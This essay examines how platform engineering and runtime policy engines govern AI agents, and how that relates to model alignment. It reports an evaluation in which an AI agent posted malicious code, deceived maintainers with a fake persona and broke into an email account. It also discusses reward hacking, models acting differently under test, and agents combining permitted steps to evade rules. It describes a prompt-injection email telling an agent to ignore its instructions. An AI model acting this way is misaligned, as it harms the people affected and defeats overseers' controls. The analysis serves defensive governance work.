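# Governing AI agents from the software platform: how platform engineering, DevSecOps and cloud security are changing, and what this means for model alignment

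## Platform teams, AI agents and two ways to make agents safe

Platform engineering means building and running shared internal tools and infrastructure so that a company's developers can ship software without arranging each part themselves. A platform team builds an internal developer platform, which gives developers self-service access to test environments, deployment, monitoring and secrets (the passwords and keys that programs use). Until recently, its users were people or scripts that people had written. Companies now also run AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions with software tools, and platform teams are starting to decide what those agents may do. The companies that train the models work on the same problem by trying to make the model itself behave well.

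### Platforms for people and scripts

Platforms grew out of DevOps. The *Glossary* of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that hosts open-source infrastructure projects, defines DevOps as a way of working in which the team that writes an application also runs it. DevOps gave teams freedom but also extra work, since each had to look after its own infrastructure. CNCF's white paper on platforms describes a remedy in which a few specialists package the common parts and everyone else requests them. A developer who needs a database fills in a form or runs a command and gets back an address and a login, without waiting for anyone to approve the request. The platform team exercised its judgement earlier, when it decided what developers could request. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, advises teams to treat the platform as an internal product with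 developers as its customers.

A golden path is a ready-made, approved way to do a common task on the platform. The name comes from Spotify, where engineers had grown tired of "rumour-driven development", in which the only way to find out how to do something was to ask a colleague. In 2020 Spotify's *How We Use Golden Paths to Solve Fragmentation in Our Software Ecosystem* defined the path as the "opinionated and supported" way to build, say, a website or a data pipeline. Engineers could leave the path, but they lost the support if they did. The accompanying tutorials took new hires through every click. The post raises a concern about making the path too short, because creating a website in three clicks would hide most of what a newcomer ought to learn. Red Hat, which sells platform software, lists build and deployment scripts, monitoring, and security policies and scans among a golden path's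 usual contents. A developer who follows the path therefore goes through the security checks without having to think about them.

DevSecOps is the practice of building security checks into software development and delivery. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its DevSecOps guide that teams "shift left" by looking for weaknesses early and adding automatic checks to the pipeline, the series of steps that builds, tests and releases each change. Some of those checks are policy as code, meaning rules written so that software can evaluate them.

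Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine for such rules (the "agent" in its name has nothing to do with AI). Its *Policy Primer via Examples* begins with a rule for Kubernetes, a common system for running software. When someone asks Kubernetes to start a program, Kubernetes sends a description of the request to the engine. The rule compares the address of the packaged program with the address of the company's store of approved packages. If they don't match, the engine returns a refusal and Kubernetes doesn't start the program. Because the engine only decides and Kubernetes enforces the decision, a security team can change the rule without changing the software that applies it. This control is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same answer, whether the request came from a person, a script or an AI agent. It is also narrow, because the rule doesn't cover why someone wants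 to run the program.

### What an AI agent is

Anthropic's Hannah Moran defined AI agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). The model receives a task and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of them. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then picks another action, and repeats this process until it finishes or asks for help. Because the model never accesses a database or mail server directly, outside controls can be applied after it writes a request and before the software carries it out.

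Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from April 2026, divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools, and the environment in which it runs. In its example, a user asks the agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads the receipt photos, sorts the costs and submits them, but the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap, so it takes a step that nobody scripted and asks the user whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again.

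This flexibility makes agents useful but also hard to approve in advance. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the same agent on the same task may take different steps on different runs, anywhere from a handful to thousands. An agent therefore has no single behaviour that a reviewer can check beforehand, as they could by reading a script.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling external tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026), published on the foundation's site, calls it the standard method for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. The agent's software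 requests the list, the model picks a tool, and the software sends the call. The MCP specification requires servers to apply access controls but only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call. The announcement of the July 2026 version reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That version removed sessions, so each request now carries its own details, and it puts the tool's name in a header outside the message body. A gateway, which is a server that checks and logs an agent's calls as they pass through it, can therefore allow or refuse a call without reading the message body. By default, though, a gateway that reads only the headers can detect a call to a search tool but not what the agent is searching for.

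### Agents on the platform and in it

The blogger dgallitelli distinguishes between agents "on" a platform and agents "in" it. An agent on the platform is a user, doing what a developer would otherwise do. For example, a coding agent told to add a feature looks up which team owns the service, requests a test database and starts a deployment. An agent in the platform is a workload, meaning running software that the platform team deploys and monitors like any other. A common example is a customer service agent that reads a ticket, looks up the account, drafts a reply and sends it.

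The two kinds of agent have different quality problems. According to dgallitelli, a coding agent with poor access to the platform writes plausible but wrong code because it lacks information about which services depend on which, while a badly supported customer-facing agent crashes in production because nobody is responsible for its reliability. Their security problems also differ. The coding agent may have permissions over live systems, while the customer service agent routinely reads text written by strangers. An agent can also be both user and workload, as when a coding agent requests deployments while running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach.

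CNCF's *Platform engineering is evolving* (2026) says that platform teams, which built their platforms for human developers, now have to give each agent a distinct identity, limited permissions and an audit trail. A distinct identity means that the agent has its own credentials, separate from those of people and ordinary services, so that a log can show which agent did what. Limiting its permissions applies the old security principle of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The article also showcases OpenChoreo, a platform project that CNCF hosts, but the change it describes doesn't depend on that product.

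### The assumptions that fail

Golden paths rested on assumptions that nobody had much reason to write down. In a sponsored article on the site Platform Engineering in November 2026, a director at Broadcom, which sells private cloud software, lists them: a human chose the path, understands what it does, and will notice if the output looks wrong. The director asserts that an agent "violates all three".

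That is right about the choice, since the model picks the action while it runs, but it seems too strong on the other two. An agent can read a tutorial at least as carefully as a new hire, and the agent in the expense example did notice that something was wrong. People also click through forms they don't understand. But the platform team no longer has a reason to count on understanding and attention. A developer who asked for one test database and got twenty would almost certainly stop and ask why, while an agent might ask or might use all twenty.

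The obvious fix is to have a person approve each important action. This helps, but becomes less effective as requests increase. Anthropic has found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review.

Companies have also commonly assumed that once they check a user's identity at login, they can trust the rest of the session. That is tolerable with a person, because the same employee is usually still there an hour later, with the same intentions. But an agent's behavior can change mid-session because of something it reads. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox reads an email telling it to ignore its previous instructions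 and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply, and the login check would not prevent this because the agent's credentials would still be valid.

Security teams were already moving away from trusting sessions before agents arrived. Zero trust, an approach NIST recommends for software development, checks identity, permission and the state of the device again at every access request. But none of those changes when an agent reads an email containing malicious instructions, so repeating the check more often won't catch the problem. The check would have to include something new, such as what the agent has read or done so far. In a simple example from Kaptein and colleagues, reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but an agent that reads confidential records and then emails an outsider may be leaking them.

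Where checks run also matters. Docker's *Runtime Enforcement, Not Runtime Advice* (2026) observes that a growing share of agents' work happens outside the usual checkpoints, such as code repositories, pipelines and deployment systems. Docker has a product interest in this claim, but the point holds up on its own, because a pipeline scan doesn't cover a command that an agent runs on a developer's laptop.

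### Who controls what

Runtime governance means controls outside the model that permit, block, record or reverse an agent's actions while it runs. It is mostly the job of the company that operates the agent. The company can log each tool call and its result, and it knows which data are confidential and which employee set the task. It can withdraw a tool, narrow a permission, cut off network access or require approval. It normally can't retrain the model unless the weights are open, and it has little insight into why the model chose an action.

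Model-level alignment is the training and testing a model's developer does to make the model pursue what the developer and users intend. Anthropic, for instance, builds training scenarios with ambiguous instructions and rewards the model for pausing to ask. It also trains the model to recognise injected instructions. A developer can change how a model tends to behave for all its customers at once, but training only makes bad behaviour less likely and doesn't rule it out. The developer also can't see most of what surrounds the agent inside a customer's company, such as who may read which file.

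The division between them is not exact. Developers also sell finished agents with built-in permission settings, and operating companies write standing instructions for the models they use. A company instruction such as "never email customer data" works only as far as the model obeys it, so the company is in effect relying on the developer's training.

The US government has begun to treat the two approaches together. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked industry about controls on the model, controls on the surrounding system, and human oversight. Its list of security risks includes hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that pursue misaligned objectives even though nobody has tampered with them. Alignment researchers have long been concerned with the last of these risks, which now appears in a security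 notice alongside remedies such as least privilege.

Runtime governance seems to complement alignment work, at least where some decisions are left to the model's judgement. If a customer service agent can issue refunds, a rule can cap each one at $200, and the cap holds however badly the model behaves. But whether a $150 refund goes to someone who deserves it still depends on the model's judgement. In practice, runtime governance could still displace alignment work. A company with good outside controls may stop asking how well its model behaves, or may feel safe enough to give a poorly understood model more power. The reverse could also happen, if a company is so confident in a well-trained model that it doesn't restrict the model's permissions.

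Sellers on each side describe the division in ways that suit them. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, says in *A Complete Guide to Agentic AI Governance* that governance "extends beyond model alignment". Anthropic, which sells models, says its own safeguards are no guarantee and urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. Both statements are consistent with the view that the layers complement each other, but neither tests it.

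### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show what a type of control could or couldn't achieve in principle, but its conclusions depend on its assumptions. Kaptein and colleagues offer no implementation or experiments, and two of the three list the company Kyvvu as an affiliation. Vendor documentation is the best record of how a product is meant to work, but it is poor evidence of the product's effectiveness. Controlled tests allow real comparisons, though in settings simpler than a live company. Anthropic concedes that each developer tests agents by its own methods, without independent verification. Incident reports describe actual harm, but only where someone noticed it and chose to publish, and they rarely include how many similar agents ran without trouble. Practitioner surveys record what people say about their own companies, often for a sponsor that sells a solution to the problems being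 surveyed. Official guidance is less commercially motivated, but it mostly sets out what organisations ought to do and seldom includes measurements of whether doing it helps.

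## What rules on an agent's actions can and cannot guarantee

A $200 cap on refunds is easy to enforce because the software only has to check the amount in each request. Many rules companies care about are harder to enforce because the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on what the agent did earlier. Two theoretical papers from 2026 describe how software could apply such rules and where it would fail. Those limits matter to the dispute over whether external controls can substitute for alignment.

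### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues begin with the execution path, the ordered list of steps an agent takes on one task. They record each step's type, input data and output data. A step can be a call to a language model, whose output may vary even when the input doesn't. It can also be a call to a tool in a fixed format, such as a database query, or the handover of a job to another agent, which then produces its own path.

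A policy is a function that the company's software runs just before the agent acts:

policy(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared state) → a number from 0 to 1

The agent input is the agent's identity and what the company has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. The path so far contains the completed steps. The proposed action has a type and input data, but no result, because it hasn't run yet. The shared state holds facts that one agent's path can't contain, such as whether another agent has opened confidential documents about a merger. The output is the probability that the action would break the rule, although most practical rules return only 0 or 1.

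Kaptein and colleagues require the policy function to be deterministic, so that an auditor can rerun any decision and get the same answer. That rules out a popular design in which a second model acts as the policy and judges the first. A company may still use such a judge, but the judge's verdict counts as one more step in the agent's path.

A policy engine intercepts each proposed action, runs all the policies and combines their outputs into a single score:

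score = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This score is meant to be the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses the task (for example, to ask a person) or blocks the action and ends the task. The formula is exact only if the rules are statistically independent, and rules about the same data usually won't be. The score also rises quickly as a company adds rules. Ten rules that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, so the engine might stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems.

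The engine's objective is to get as much useful work as possible out of all the company's agents while keeping the expected number of violations under a limit called the risk budget. Without the goal of useful work, the best engine would block everything. A budget of 0.1 means the company tolerates an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks finishing at any moment. This count seems to have a gap, because the budget uses the score at a task's last step. An agent that emailed confidential data and then wrote a harmless log entry could finish with a score of zero, unless the company writes its rules to carry the earlier score forward.

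### Where permissions and prompts fit

Ordinary access control is a simple special case. It checks whether the agent may use this type of action, and returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. It doesn't use the path, the shared state or the content of the action. The Kubernetes rule about approved packages does examine the content of a request, but not what came before it.

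Prompts fit the framework less neatly. An instruction such as "never email customer data" works only if the model obeys it, and it doesn't calculate a score. Kaptein and colleagues call prompts a special case of the framework in their abstract, but conclude in the formal section that prompting is "not a case at all", which seems right. The nearest equivalent would be a policy that returns 0 for every action, combined with a change in which actions the agent proposes. Alignment training belongs in the same category as prompting, since it too only changes which paths are likely.

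### Two allowed actions, one forbidden sequence

Suppose a customer service agent may read customer records and may send email. The company adds a rule that the agent must not email an outside address once it has read a customer record. The answers then look like this, with 0 for allowed and 1 for forbidden:

| Path so far | Proposed action | Access control | Path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Read a customer record | 0 | 0 |
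| Nothing | Email an outside address | 0 | 0 |
| Has read a customer record | Email an outside address | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows contain the same email. Access control gives the same result for both because it doesn't take the agent's earlier steps into account. The engine can apply the rule without rereading the whole path by keeping a yes-or-no flag for whether the agent has opened a customer record and updating it after each step. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a few such flags are enough for most practical rules, so checking the thousandth step takes about as long as checking the third.

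This rule would also stop the agent from doing its job, since most of customer service involves reading a customer's record and then writing to that customer. The company could instead allow the email if the address matches the record the agent has just read, require a person's approval, or use a graded rule. In the version Kaptein and colleagues suggest, each piece of data has a sensitivity level, and the score for an outside email is the highest level the agent has accessed divided by the maximum possible level. A record rated 8 out of 10 would give 0.8, a price list rated 1 would give 0.1, and the company would choose the threshold.

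Each of these repairs lets some bad emails through. A matching address doesn't show that the reply is correct or that the attachment belongs to that customer. Checking those things requires understanding the email, and the engine was supposed to work without that kind of judgement.

### What the guarantee depends on

If everything works, the forbidden sequence can't happen, whatever the model proposes. But "if everything works" covers a lot.

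Every action has to pass through the engine before it takes effect. If the agent's own code is responsible for calling the engine, the agent may skip the call. Some outside agent services provide only logs, so the engine can report their violations but not prevent them. The steps also have to be small enough to inspect. An agent that can write code could put the reading and the emailing into one script, which the engine would treat as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a sandbox that exposes each system call inside the script, but they say connecting it to the engine is an unsolved engineering problem.

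The rules also depend on correct information. The graded rule fails if somebody has copied customer data into a spreadsheet without a sensitivity label. Rules that span several agents require an up-to-date shared state, and Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Kyvvu, acknowledge that the company's engine may miss violations when many agents run at once. If the engine goes down, the company using it must either stop all its agents or let them run unchecked.

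Agents that plan around the rules are a harder problem. The framework assumes that agents don't do this, an assumption Kaptein and colleagues considered reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but fragile. An agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could, in principle, learn to combine low-scoring steps into a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that simulating where the agent's path is heading before allowing the next step might prevent this. But the simulation would probably need a model, which would bring back the unpredictability they wanted to keep out.

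The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these conditions hold in a real company. By its own account, the scores in Kyvvu's engine currently measure how serious a concern is, not how likely a violation is. That undermines the risk budget for now, because adding up severity ratings doesn't produce an expected number of violations.

### One decision, four points of enforcement

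*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) starts from a different problem. A large company already has several systems that could stop an agent, but each checks only part of what the agent does. Network controls determine which machines may communicate, identity systems issue credentials, endpoint controls check the machine or container where the agent runs, and data controls limit which records it can reach. All four might approve an action that the company would refuse if it reviewed the whole action.

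Tallam's proposal, from June 2026, moves the decision from these four "planes" to a fifth, the reasoning plane, which has the agent's plan, the history of the session and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. The reasoning plane decides once and sends an instruction to each of the other four. In the customer service example, it could let the agent read the record and then have the identity system issue a credential that no longer permits outside email, while the network controls close the route to outside mail servers. By default, the action doesn't go ahead if a required plane can't carry out its instruction.

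The design covers some things that policies on paths do not, including delegation. Suppose an employee who may read, edit and delete accounts gives a planning agent permission to read and edit, and the planning agent gives a helper permission only to read. The helper then can't edit anything, even if its own credentials would normally allow it, because its authority is limited to the permissions that every link in the chain shares. Besides allowing or blocking an action, Tallam's reasoning plane can pause the agent, pass the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, rewrite the action or wait for some condition. It can also undo what has happened, although some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

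Tallam wants the reasoning plane to operate at seven points in an agent's work, from the forming of a plan to the final audit record. The plan is the most valuable point to check because the agent hasn't acted yet. However, few agent runtimes (the software that runs the model's loop) offer a way to intercept the plan, and the only point where all of them allow interception is just before a tool call. The claim that no violation can get through at an unmonitored point therefore depends on software that most companies don't have. Even where a plan can be checked, the check helps only if the model then follows the plan.

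Tallam tested a working decision engine with a simulated agent and simulated planes. The engine computed the right authority for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't hold. Decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. When Tallam replayed an attack that read a confidential document and then sent a message outside, the engine narrowed the agent's permissions. These results show that the code is fast and follows its own specification. Tallam leaves to future work the question of how well it would protect a company with a live agent. The paper gives an address for Tallam at Kamiwaza, an AI company, and discloses that Tallam belongs to an industry working group on the same subject.

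If the reasoning plane makes every decision, an attacker who takes it over controls them all, which Tallam acknowledges would be catastrophic. Four separate systems with partial information can each be wrong, but an attacker has to get past all of them.

Tallam also states that the architecture governs actions, not the model's behaviour. If a model keeps making poor choices within its authority, the architecture won't improve them.

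### Two meanings of "displace"

The worry that runtime governance will displace alignment can mean two things. Good outside rules may substitute for alignment, so that a company needs less of it because the rules work. Or runtime governance may divert money, staff and political attention from alignment, whether or not the rules work.

An undated blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, gives a clear example of substitution, an image classifier inside a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system allows no other output, whatever the model's abilities or goals, so the safety comes from the system. The argument is sound for that system, but companies buy agents because they can do many things, and each added tool lets an agent do more. Substitution is therefore a matter of degree. Rules might provide nearly all the safety needed for an agent that reads public documents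 and writes drafts for a person to check. They would provide much less of it for an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because the engine can fail to distinguish a bad deal from a good one.

Whether rules draw money and attention away from alignment is a separate question from how well they work, and no theory of policy engines can settle it. Rules could be a poor substitute for alignment and still attract the money, because a company can buy a policy engine and show its logs to an auditor but can't easily buy a better-aligned model than its supplier offers. Rules could also work well and free alignment researchers to concentrate on the problems that rules can't solve.

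### Safety as a property of deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about a model's safety can't be answered without specifying where and how people will use it. For example, a phishing email that urges the reader to click a link before a deadline can read like any ordinary email, because the harm is in the page behind the link, which the model isn't shown. The only way to guarantee that a model never helps a phisher would be to have it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse to be tools outside the model that stop attacks where they arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

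They add that misuse is much easier to detect by looking back over an account's hundreds of requests than by judging each request as it arrives. The case for policies on paths is similar, because a longer record contains evidence that a single request doesn't.

Their more recent essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), applies the idea to society as a whole. It favours a broad set of defences in which alignment is "only one part". They consider resilience, roughly society's ability to absorb harm and adapt, the most neglected part and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, good behaviour by one company's model won't protect anybody from someone else's model. The essay announces a research organisation that will study these questions, so they have a stake in the answer. It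 openly argues for moving effort towards other defences, but presents this as correcting an imbalance and doesn't propose giving up on alignment.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded part of this in their essay, writing that aligning models isn't useless and that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context.

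A bigger problem with applying the 2024 essay to company agents is that it is mainly about misuse, where the person giving the instructions has bad intentions. A company's agent usually works for someone who wants the job done properly, so the more likely problems are accidents, prompt injection and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to many such cases.

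Whether the model or the policy engine has more of the relevant context depends on the decision. The model behind a chatbot may have no information about the person typing, but a customer service agent has read the ticket, the account history and the refund policy. The policy engine may have only a note that the agent opened a record. The model therefore has more context for deciding whether the customer deserves the refund, but the engine has more for deciding whether another agent is working for a rival client.

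### Danger that begins in training

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), published in Forbes Australia, reports on the lectures he gave alongside Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto that November. They worry that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping, and that models are learning to game the scoring. If so, the problem exists before any company deploys the model and carries over into every deployment.

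Rules against such a model would be hard to write because it can pursue a bad aim through permitted actions. Christiano's example comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete a challenge. When human maintainers stood in the way, it hid what it had done and created a second persona, posing as a user, to persuade them that the request was reasonable. An engine might well allow an agent to open an account and leave a comment. The deception made these actions harmful, but an engine that records only types of action and data labels has no field for recording it.

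The argument gets stronger as models improve. Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano thinks there is about a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them. A system capable of that could presumably work out what a company's policy engine checks for, which is the case Kaptein and colleagues set aside.

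One reply is that outside rules work without any knowledge of the agent's motives. In the GitHub case, the agent also broke into a maintainer's email account. A sandbox with no route to GitHub or the mail server would have prevented the whole episode without anyone having to detect a lie, assuming the task required neither. Such rules work when someone can name the dangerous action or destination in advance and the agent can do its job without it.

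Another reply, based on Christiano's own doubts, is that training may not be able to remove the danger even if the danger begins there. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), he expects that fixing reward hacks and grading models better will help for the next few model generations. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. His main practical proposal there is for AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which is a control outside the model.

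Kapoor and colleagues would dispute the premise. They take advanced AI seriously but think that organisations and institutions will set the pace of change more than the technology will, and they criticise the assumption that a superintelligence would overcome such obstacles. Their argument is a reason to doubt a takeover within three years, but it applies less to the smaller problem of an agent that deceives a colleague to finish its task, which does not require superintelligence.

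### Layers that complement each other

The remaining position is that training and outside rules do different jobs and a company needs both. Tallam calls model alignment "essential" even with all five planes in place. Kaptein and colleagues recommend a layered defence, in which instructions lead the model to propose fewer bad actions and access control removes whole categories of action. Training also affects what the model does in situations that no written rule covers.

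Some texts that appear to support this position support a narrower one. In *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, Cruz (2026) argues that a runtime layer "complements, rather than replaces" existing systems. Cruz lists the software that serves models, frameworks that organise an agent's steps, monitoring tools, and safety policies and filters, but not training.

The main challenge comes from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), which points out that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. The paper compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing. It doesn't study policy engines, but the same reasoning applies to them.

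How much protection runtime checks provide depends on how well they match the mistakes a model makes. Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 1% of tasks (all figures here are illustrative, not measured). If the checks miss 5% of those errors, 50 in every 100,000 tasks go wrong. If they miss half, 500 do. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, and the checks may be the same software.

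The same calculation shows why it is tempting to substitute checks for a more reliable model. If checks miss only 5% of errors, a model that errs in 20% of tasks causes no more harm than an unchecked model that errs in 1%. If checks miss half of errors, the model can err in no more than 2% of tasks for the same result. A company that chooses the model with the 20% error rate because it believes its checks miss 5% of errors, when they actually miss 50%, will have harm in 10% of tasks instead of the expected 1%.

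Running the checks on a standard collection of bad actions can give the wrong miss rate, because those may not be the bad actions the model takes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 tasks, and the checks catch 950 and miss 50. The developer then retrains the model and removes 900 errors, all of a kind the checks already caught, such as emails to forbidden addresses. The model now makes only 100 errors, but the checks still miss the same 50. Just as many tasks go wrong as before, and the miss rate has risen from 5% to 50%. Multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate would predict 5 bad tasks instead of 50.

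If the developer had instead removed 40 of the 50 errors that the checks missed, the model would still make 960 errors and would score barely better on a test, but only 10 tasks in 100,000 would go wrong. Alignment work helps a company with good rules most when it reduces the errors those rules can't describe, such as an unfair refund below the cap or a misleading message to a permitted address. This is the best argument for the complementary view, but it supports the view only when training targets such errors, because training aimed at what the rules already catch adds little.

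An attacker who writes a prompt injection will look for an instruction that the model follows and the checks allow, so the miss rate may be far higher under attack than for ordinary mistakes. The model may also behave differently in a test than in real work. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of a test, and reports his view that they already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. A miss rate measured in a test might therefore reflect errors that the model makes only when it believes it is being watched.

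Stricter checks can also block sound tasks. If they wrongly stopped 2% of the 99,000 sound tasks in the original example, they would block 1,980 of them while catching 950 bad ones. Staff would probably press for looser rules, which would raise the miss rate again.

A company has to measure the miss rate on its own agent's real errors, and again whenever the model or the rules change. The errors that the checks caught are already in the log. To estimate how many they missed, people have to review a random sample of the tasks that passed. If 0.05% of those tasks went wrong, reviewers would need to read about 2,000 to expect to find one error.

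## How internal developer platforms and delivery pipelines are being rebuilt

It is easier to check an agent's actions, or sample its finished tasks for review, if all its work passes through one place. Vendors and industry bodies argue that this place should be the internal developer platform. Most of their accounts are articles, forecasts and product descriptions, which can't show that customers use a feature or that it works.

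### From fulfilling requests to authorising them

Several publications call the change "platform engineering 2.0", after a 2026 Weave Intelligence report of that name that Broadcom commissioned. "1.0" means the golden paths and self-service platforms that companies built between about 2019 and 2025, and "2.0" extends them to AI software and agents. Pankaj Gupta, the Broadcom product marketing director who argued that agents break the assumptions behind golden paths, co-wrote the report.

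In the article for Platform Engineering, Gupta describes older platforms as built to fulfil developers' requests quickly, replacing a two-week wait with a two-minute form. Agents send requests directly to the platform's APIs (the interfaces programs use to call each other), often with nobody watching each call. Gupta concludes that the platform's job shifts to deciding "whether machine intent may become enterprise action".

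Older platforms also authorised requests, though only in advance, so the contrast is too sharp. Gupta adds a fresh decision on every tool call. Suppose a coding agent asks for a copy of a customer database to reproduce a bug. An older platform would grant the request if the agent's role allowed it. A platform that authorises each call could grant the request at nine o'clock and refuse an identical one at ten, because the agent has since read a support ticket from a stranger and may be following instructions hidden in it.

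Gupta lists seven "control surfaces" for limiting an agent, beginning with identity and capability. Identity establishes who is acting. Each agent gets an identity tied to the person who delegated the task, instead of using a service account that fifty workflows might share. Capability determines what the agent can reach, for example through a registry that offers it only certain tools. In the database example, identity would let an investigator trace the request to one agent and one employee, and capability would determine whether the agent could request customer data at all, but neither would distinguish the nine o'clock request from the ten o'clock one.

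The report also sets out five "pillars", which VMware, part of Broadcom, explains on its blog. An AI-native platform supplies the specialised chips, model servers, MCP servers and isolated environments that AI software needs. A multi-persona platform serves data scientists, security teams, business managers and agents as well as developers. With embedded FinOps (the management of cloud spending), teams consider cost before they spend money. Security "shifts down" into the infrastructure to catch what early checks miss. A composable architecture consists of parts that a team can swap without disturbing the rest of the platform.

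VMware calls infrastructure the foundation of all five pillars, but it has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells infrastructure, as well as the platform for running agents described in VMware's *Introducing Tanzu Platform 10.4*. In July, CNCF (2026) published the same five pillars in more cautious terms, calling "2.0" a framework for discussion and predicting only that AI systems "may increasingly become consumers" of platforms. That post isn't independent support, however, because it refers readers to the Broadcom report at the end.

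### Four mechanisms and a forecast for each

A January forecast by CNCF (2026) sorts a platform's controls into four mechanisms. Suppose a developer plans to put product photos online in a folder that anyone on the internet can open. A golden path would offer an approved way to publish the photos from a private folder. If the developer ignored it, a guardrail would block the creation of the public folder. If someone made the folder public later, a safety net would detect the change and help to reverse it. If the company had a good reason to make an exception, a person would decide through manual review.

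| Mechanism | What it does already | What CNCF forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden paths | Make the approved choice the easiest one | Agents build infrastructure from a plain-language request, remove unused resources and improve the paths |
| Guardrails | Block actions that would threaten security or stability | Agents write rules from compliance requirements, respond to new vulnerabilities and reverse unauthorised changes |
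| Safety nets | Detect failures and help systems recover | Agents predict outages, find causes and carry out repairs |
| Manual review | Leaves risky, complex or costly decisions to people | Agents prepare a risk report with a score and a recommendation, and people still decide |

Everything in the right-hand column is a prediction. CNCF bases these predictions on conversations with platform teams at large companies and on broader industry signals, some of them weak. For example, it treats the low uptake of chaos engineering (deliberately breaking parts of a system to test its recovery) as a sign that the market is ready for automatic recovery. Low uptake could just as easily mean that companies are slow to adopt such practices.

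Some of the predictions would also make deterministic controls depend on a model's judgement, which would weaken their main advantage. CNCF expects agents to translate requirements such as the payment-card industry's security standard into deterministic guardrails. A model would then have chosen what each rule covers, and if it left out one kind of database, the rule would miss that kind every time. CNCF also expects the agent that enforces the guardrails to produce the audit evidence about them, so an auditor would depend on the same agent for both the control and the proof that it worked. Companies that did this would rely more on their model's good behaviour, unless people reviewed the rules and a separate system kept the logs.

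Even manual review would change, since a busy reviewer might simply accept the agent's recommendation.

CNCF expected golden paths, guardrails and safety nets to become almost fully autonomous. Gupta is less optimistic, even though he sells a platform. In Techstrong TV's *AI Native Platforms Define Platform Engineering with Pankaj Gupta*, he says a platform that repairs, scales and secures itself is "very far off at this moment" and prioritizes using agents safely.

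### Agents in the company catalogue

Developer portals, the websites staff use to access a platform, commonly include a catalogue of the company's software and the team responsible for each item. Vendors are extending the idea to agents. *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, from the analyst firm Forrester, describes software that oversees all of a company's agent systems. Its functions include keeping a single accurate list of agents and their permissions, applying policies while the agents run, and monitoring what they do. GitLab, which sells software for storing and delivering code, has set up a team for this kind of product. According to GitLab's *AI Control Plane Group* (2026), the team came out of a reorganisation and has no predecessor. Its creation suggests that GitLab takes the problem seriously, but doesn't show what the team has built.

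For a customer service agent that issues refunds, a useful entry would list its purpose, model, tools and permissions, and the team that is responsible for it. The owner should be a team because an agent may keep running after the employee who set it up has left. The log, rather than the entry, should record who delegated each task, because that changes from one task to the next.

Adding an agent to a list doesn't restrict it. MongoDB, which sells database software, says the same of tool registries. A registry can show whether the security team has approved a tool, but the review happens elsewhere and a separate policy layer enforces access. The registry is still useful when an agent that worked last week starts to fail, because staff can check whether someone has changed the tool's description or the service behind it.

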